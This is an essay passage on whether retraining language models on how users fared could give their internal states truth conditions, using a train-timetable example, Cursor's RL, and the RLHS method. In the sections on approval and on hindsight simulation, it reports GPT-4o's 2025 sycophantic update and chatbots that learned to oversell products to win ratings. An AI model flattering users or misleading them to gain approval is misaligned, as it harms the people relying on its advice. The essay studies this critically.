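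## Models retrained on how their users fared

When the Kenyan milk seller told his adviser that the yoghurt hadn't sold, his message could affect only the rest of that conversation. The developers could have collected thousands of such reports, worked out which suggestions had helped, and adjusted the model's weights to make similar suggestions more likely. The model's answers to later users would then depend partly on how earlier users had fared.

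A feedback loop of this kind is the best case for borrowed success. The traveller and the man at the library acted too late to affect the model that had answered them, because that sender could no longer learn. With such a loop, their results could help shape the next version. Whether this would give the model's internal states truth conditions depends partly on what the company records.

### Approval, acceptance and results

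Suppose the railway has moved the last train from 23:40 to 23:10, and the model prints the old time in some conversations and the new time in others. The company could record whether a traveller gives the answer a thumbs up when she reads it, which is a sign of approval. It could record whether she copies the time into her calendar, which shows that she has accepted the answer into her plans. Or it could find out whether she got home, which is the result of acting on it. These invented figures show how often each signal is favourable:

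| What the company records | After "23:40" (false) | After "23:10" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on reading | 90% | 70% |
| Acceptance into a calendar | 80% | 80% |
| Getting home | 5% | 90% |

Travellers prefer the later train time because it leaves time for dessert. They copy both times equally often because nobody at the table knows which is right. Only the figures for how many travellers get home depend on when the trains actually run.

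A simple model of training shows what follows. Let q be the probability that the model prints "23:40" and not "23:10", and let z be an internal score that fixes this probability, so that q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let r₁ be the share of favourable signals after "23:40" and r₂ the share after "23:10". Training moves z in the direction that raises the average reward. With a step size of 1, the average change is:

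> change in z = q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₂)

If q starts at 0.5, one step of training on approval changes z by 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 and raises q to 0.512. One step of training on results changes z by 0.25 × (−0.85) = −0.2125 and lowers q to 0.447. Training on acceptance leaves both unchanged. Over many steps, training on approval would teach the model to print the false time, while training on results would teach it to print the true one. A real model has billions of weights instead of one score, but training adjusts them on the same principle.

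OpenAI described a real case of training partly on users' approval in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

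Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. Because OpenAI didn't blame the ratings alone, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of training on approval. It is still consistent with what one would expect from such training, because users can like an answer before they discover the harm from acting on it, as the people who regretted sending Claude's messages probably did.

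If approval preserved M, the state behind an answer, then M's function is to lead to answers that readers like. On a theory that derives content from such functions, M might represent that this reader hopes to stay late. The last train would be relevant to that function only as far as it affected which answers readers liked.

Acceptance is a stricter test, and programmers supply a great deal of it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, offers a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which she can accept with a single key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company explains that it puts a new version of the model into service, records which suggestions people accept, and trains the next version on those records. It illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the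 chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

> 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours making a suggestion only if the chance of a programmer accepting it is above 25 per cent. Cursor reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

A programmer has to work with the code she accepts, so she has more reason to check it than someone who presses a thumbs-up button. She may also be able to see at once that a line is right. But the model is rewarded when she accepts a line, even if she later discovers that it deletes customers' records, so acceptance mainly selects for code that looks right to a competent person at the time.

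### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Results are harder to collect, since most readers close the application before they act and never report what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a substitute called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They test it on a chatbot that advises customers in an online shop, and also on restaurant recommendations and advice about choosing courses. In the shop, the method works like this:

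1. A simulated customer, played by another language model, has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about several products.
2. The chatbot answers, and the customer decides whether to buy.
3. The simulation continues and shows what follows, for example that the customer has bought a television without 8K.
4. The customer rates the chatbot's help in the light of this outcome.
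5. Training uses the ratings to make the better-rated kinds of answer more likely.

Ordinary preference training omits the third step, so raters have to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's promises influence their guess. When the researchers trained chatbots on ratings given before the outcome, customers became more satisfied with the conversations but worse off, because the chatbots learned to make products sound better than they were. Training on ratings given after the outcome made the chatbots more truthful and led to better purchases. In a separate study, human participants also did better with the chatbots trained on the later ratings and regretted fewer of their choices.

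However, nobody watched a television during the training, and the scenario's description of each product determines whether a purchase was good, much as the rules and the list of moves determine the position in Othello. The states that training favours might therefore represent facts about the scenario, and showing that they represent televisions would take a further argument.

The difference is greater if a language model has to guess the outcome from general knowledge. A simulator that wrongly treated sodium bromide as safe to put on food would simulate a customer who eats it for three months and rates the advice highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that hindsight reduces misleading answers even if the outcomes come from the chatbot's own picture of the world, because the rating no longer depends on what the chatbot promised. Training on such ratings could make a chatbot more honest without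 making its picture of the world more accurate.

### From reward to representation

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that even ordinary preference training can give internal states functions that concern the world. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state represents a feature of the world only if it carries information about that feature and selection or learning preserved it because it carried that information. They think text can supply the information, just as most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written.

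To show that training can meet the other condition, they distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are broader goals it achieves by doing so, such as describing something accurately. In preference training, developers include questions with only one true answer and tell reviewers to rank responses by norms such as truthfulness. True responses then earn more reward, so training preserves the states that help produce them because of the information those states carry. If such a state later leads to a false answer, it has failed to do what training preserved it for, and it misrepresents the world.

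Coelho Mollo and Millière also remark that helpfulness, another common norm, depends on success in real tasks. Instructions for mending a puncture are helpful only if the tyre then holds air. This brings their argument close to borrowed success, but a reviewer who ranks two sets of instructions on a screen usually tries neither before judging which would work, so her ranking depends on tyres only through what she already knows about them.

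Several critics focus on this dependence. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) holds that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the training data and feedback, and that those people can easily distort the truths. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards the beliefs that people express in texts and in their annotations of outputs. Cojocariu points out that the model receives only a number from a reviewer. The reviewer compares the answer with her own beliefs, which she may have formed by dealing with the world, but the number only makes the model more likely to produce text that she would approve of.

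These objections apply to training on reviewers' judgments but not to training on results, or at least not in the same way. Reviewers who share a model's mistake will reward it, as in the library case, but a user who arrives after the train has left will miss it even if everyone believed the departure time the model gave. Training on whether users got home would therefore select for tracking when trains actually leave rather than when people believe they leave.

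A company would often have to ask users how they had fared, and their beliefs would affect their replies. A woman who took a train knows whether she got home, but a man who took a useless remedy for a cold may sincerely report that it worked, because colds get better anyway. Training on such reports would favor answers about remedies that people credit with their recovery. Station gate records would be better evidence about trains than a questionnaire, and for colds the company would need a comparison with people who had taken nothing.

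Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars, where it keeps telling them to step outside for fresh air. He says its associations would begin to change only when the settlers' writing entered a later training corpus. The change could come sooner if the developers trained the model on the results of its advice. A record that the settlers who followed the advice had suffocated would make the model less likely to repeat it, even if nobody had written about Martian air.

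He would probably answer that the model still has nothing at stake. When a frog's detector misfires, the frog goes hungry, but when the model is wrong, the settlers suffocate and the model only receives a lower number. He takes this separation to show that a model's connection with the world belongs to other people.

Animal breeding suggests that the separation matters less than he thinks. Pointers are dogs that freeze in front of hidden birds, and breeders favoured those whose pointing helped hunters find game. A pointer that freezes in front of an empty bush has made a mistake, even though the hunter is the one who goes without a bird. But a pointer also has its own nose and appetite, so it would represent many things even if nobody hunted with it. The comparison therefore shows only that one creature's success can explain another's signals, if that success affects which signallers exist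 later.

Wojciech Kryszak raised a different worry in a comment on the 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Engineers also tune a PID controller, a simple device that might keep a boiler at a steady temperature, until it behaves successfully by their standards. He asks what important difference there is between its internal states and a language model's. If the argument from training is sound, the controller's states may have content too. A signal in the controller could represent that the water is too cold, though almost nobody would say that the controller believes it. The post says that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind or understanding language.

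### Whether fine-tuning is too small

Grindrod objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, made the difference between having content and lacking it. People ask whether language models mean anything because the models perform so well, and he argues that pretraining produces most of that performance. Anyone who used one of the larger models as a chatbot before fine-tuning could see this. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the pretrained model beat the best earlier results on a range of language tasks, including those of fine-tuned models. He also cites Lederman and Mahowald's observation that models without preference training produce text that seems meaningful.

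His evidence comes from an earlier generation of models, as he partly acknowledges. He expected the same to be true of GPT-4 but could not confirm it, because OpenAI's technical report focused on a version that had already gone through preference training. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that fine-tuning has since become increasingly central to what models can do.

The size of a procedure is a poor guide to its effect on functions. A factory does nearly all the work of making a key and supplies nearly all the metal, but the key has the function of opening a particular door because of the few notches a locksmith files into it. A short period of training on results could likewise give some of a model's states a function that pretraining had not given them.

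The comparison also supports part of Grindrod's view, since the notches in a key don't explain why it is made of brass. Similarly, if M arose in pretraining because "23:10" was common in the training text, and training on results neither changed M nor helped to keep it, then readers' journeys explain nothing about M. Adding a feedback loop at the end of training is not enough to give every state in a model a reader-based function.

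Grindrod also argues that being good at prediction after pretraining doesn't by itself show that a model has the function of representing the world. Suppose somebody trained a language model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions had no relation to anything in the world. The model would probably still become good at predicting the next token and could produce new text that resembled its training text.

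We can add a feedback loop to his example. Suppose the company shows two strings of this language to hunters who have to choose between a quail net and a pheasant net. The model receives a photograph of the track and prints one of the strings, and a hunter chooses a net. After each successful hunt, the model and the hunter both become more likely to repeat what they did, as in the two-signal game, and they may settle on a code in which one string goes with quail.

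In this case, readers' successes help give the printed strings their truth conditions. The strings had no meaning before the hunters acted on them, so the hunters could not have understood them first. M, the state that leads the model to print the string for quail, also persists because quail were there when hunters read that string. Borrowed success seems to give the right answer for both the strings and M.

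Readers know what English sentences mean before the training begins, so retraining an ordinary chatbot on how its users fared could contribute only to the content of M.

### Keeping a state or keeping a product

For the loop to contribute to M's content, it isn't enough that readers did well and that M survived. M must have survived because it matched the world when they did well. Let p be the proposed truth condition. At the least, the following must have been true during training:

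> average reward when M occurs and p holds > average reward when M occurs and p doesn't hold

This condition is easy to satisfy when the answer is "23:10" and the reward is for getting home, since travellers get home far more often if a train leaves at that time. But other states may produce more reward. Suppose the timetable alternates between 23:40 in summer and 23:10 in winter. A state that tracks the season and prints the right time gets 90 per cent of travellers home. A cautious state that prints "22:30" all year gets 93 per cent home, because they have time to recover from a wrong turning. If the company rewards only getting home, training will favour the cautious state, even though it doesn't track the timetable at all.

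The travellers also wanted to stay at dinner. If the company deducts 0.10 for sending people away much too early, the cautious state earns 0.83 and the state that tracks the season earns 0.90, so training favours the second. Whether training on results favours true answers therefore depends on how much of what readers want is included in the reward. Cursor's reward works the same way. A model that showed no suggestions would never be penalised, so training favours showing them only because an accepted suggestion earns 0.75.

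Companies also select whole products when they keep a model that customers like and withdraw another. Nicholas Shea's theory might seem to make this kind of selection sufficient for content. He holds that an effect can become a function through natural selection, learning, or its contribution to an organism's persistence. *The Vector Grounding Problem* also includes persistence, alongside reproduction, in its condition on selection. A chatbot persists as long as enough customers pay for it, and correct departure times help keep customers.

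How much they help is the difficulty. Suppose that 95 of every 100 questions are about recipes and five are about trains, and that customers stay in proportion to the share of answers that served them well. These figures are invented:

| | Good recipe answers | Good train answers | Good answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| Model B | 80% | 90% | 80.5% |

The company keeps model A, along with the state that usually leads travellers to the wrong time. Animals have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a harmful gene can spread if it lies next to a useful one. But over many generations, reproduction separates neighbouring genes, and selection can then act on each one individually. A company that chooses between two finished models keeps or discards the state for trains together with the states for recipes.

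Suppose a model that is trained on each of its answers gives a traveller a departure time of 23:10. After she gets home, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the probability of that answer, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Weights that made no difference to the answer stay as they were. The reward for a good journey therefore mostly affects the states that helped to produce the departure time, whereas a reward for keeping a customer affects everything in the model equally.

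A single reward still covers a whole reply. If the model tells the traveller about the train and adds a joke about railway coffee, the reward for her safe return reinforces the joke too. Training can separate the two only by comparing many replies, including some with the joke and a wrong time and others with the right time and no joke. The same method separated the traveller's belief about the departure time from her belief about the platform, but here the training algorithm makes the comparison, and the comparison changes the states themselves.

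Success in the world can give a language model's outputs content only if the model is trained on that success. SayCan, a robotics project, used a language model to break requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot could carry out. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that the robot's movements did not connect the language model to the world in the required way, because nobody trained the model on whether the robot succeeded. By contrast, if developers train an agent that buys train tickets through a website on whether its purchases go through, the agent's own successes can give its outputs content, without relying on the successes of people who read them.

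### When content would begin

*The Vector Grounding Problem* considers two imaginary cases, Swamp LLM and Lucky Pre-Training, that test how much history matters. Like Davidson's Swampman, a Swamp LLM arises by accident. For example, lightning might strike a data centre and leave on a disk the exact weights of a model that a company has trained on results for years. Both models would print "23:10" in reply to the same question, and their readers would get home equally often.

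Borrowed success as first stated gives M the same truth condition in both models, since it depends only on what would make readers' actions succeed. If content requires a history of selection, M represents the departure time in the trained model and nothing in the accidental one. This may seem hard to accept, because no reader or engineer could tell the models apart by examining them. Someone who requires a history can reply that thousands of journeys help explain why the trained model prints "23:10", while the accidental model prints it by an extraordinary coincidence.

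In Lucky Pre-Training, a model gets the right states from pretraining by luck. Its weights are exactly those that training on results would have given it, and the company trains it on results anyway. The probability of the false answer "23:40" is already 0.001, so one step changes z by only about 0.001 × (−0.85) = −0.00085. Training on the journeys therefore barely changes the model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the relevant states as ones that persist through fine-tuning because their information matters to success. On that description, training could give a state its function by preserving it as well as by creating it. Natural selection often preserves a gene this way, by removing harmful mutations long after the gene evolved. In a language model, training on recipes may disturb the weights that M depends on, and training on the travellers' results may then restore them. M would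 then persist because of those results, even though it first arose by chance.

But if M was never at risk of being lost, the journeys didn't preserve it, just as a prop under a shelf doesn't hold the shelf up if the brackets are strong enough to hold it alone. A defender could reply that the results would have corrected M if it had gone wrong, but a history was required so that content would depend on what actually happened rather than on what would have happened.

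Suppose the company now starts to train the Swamp LLM on results, and the model is at first equally likely to print either time. The first travellers' journeys can't affect the states behind their own answers, because those states have already occurred. With the figures from the first table, one training step raises the probability of "23:10" from 0.5 to 0.553, so these journeys explain a little of what the next travellers read. After a hundred steps, the probability is about 0.99, and nearly all of the model's preference for 23:10 is due to the trains that people caught or missed. M would presumably acquire its content gradually over those steps, with no obvious point at which it began.

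Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a function can also begin and end within a single conversation, with the weights unchanged. They argue that a prompt containing several correct examples of a task can set a standard that the model's next answer meets or fails to meet. For example, a traveller could list the actual departure times of five trains and ask about a sixth. The model would lose whatever it learned from her list when the conversation ended. Cojocariu considers this an even weaker case than preference training, because the model learns only from text. The times on the traveller's list could still come from her own journeys, provided she wrote them down correctly.

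Once results have shaped M over many updates, M can also be false. Suppose the railway moves the last train to 22:50 the day after an update. M still occurs, the model prints "23:10", and a traveller arrives at an empty platform. M represents a train at 23:10 because of earlier travellers' journeys, so her failed journey shows that M was false that evening. Her failure will also make "23:10" a little less likely after the next update, but it doesn't change what M represented when she read the answer.
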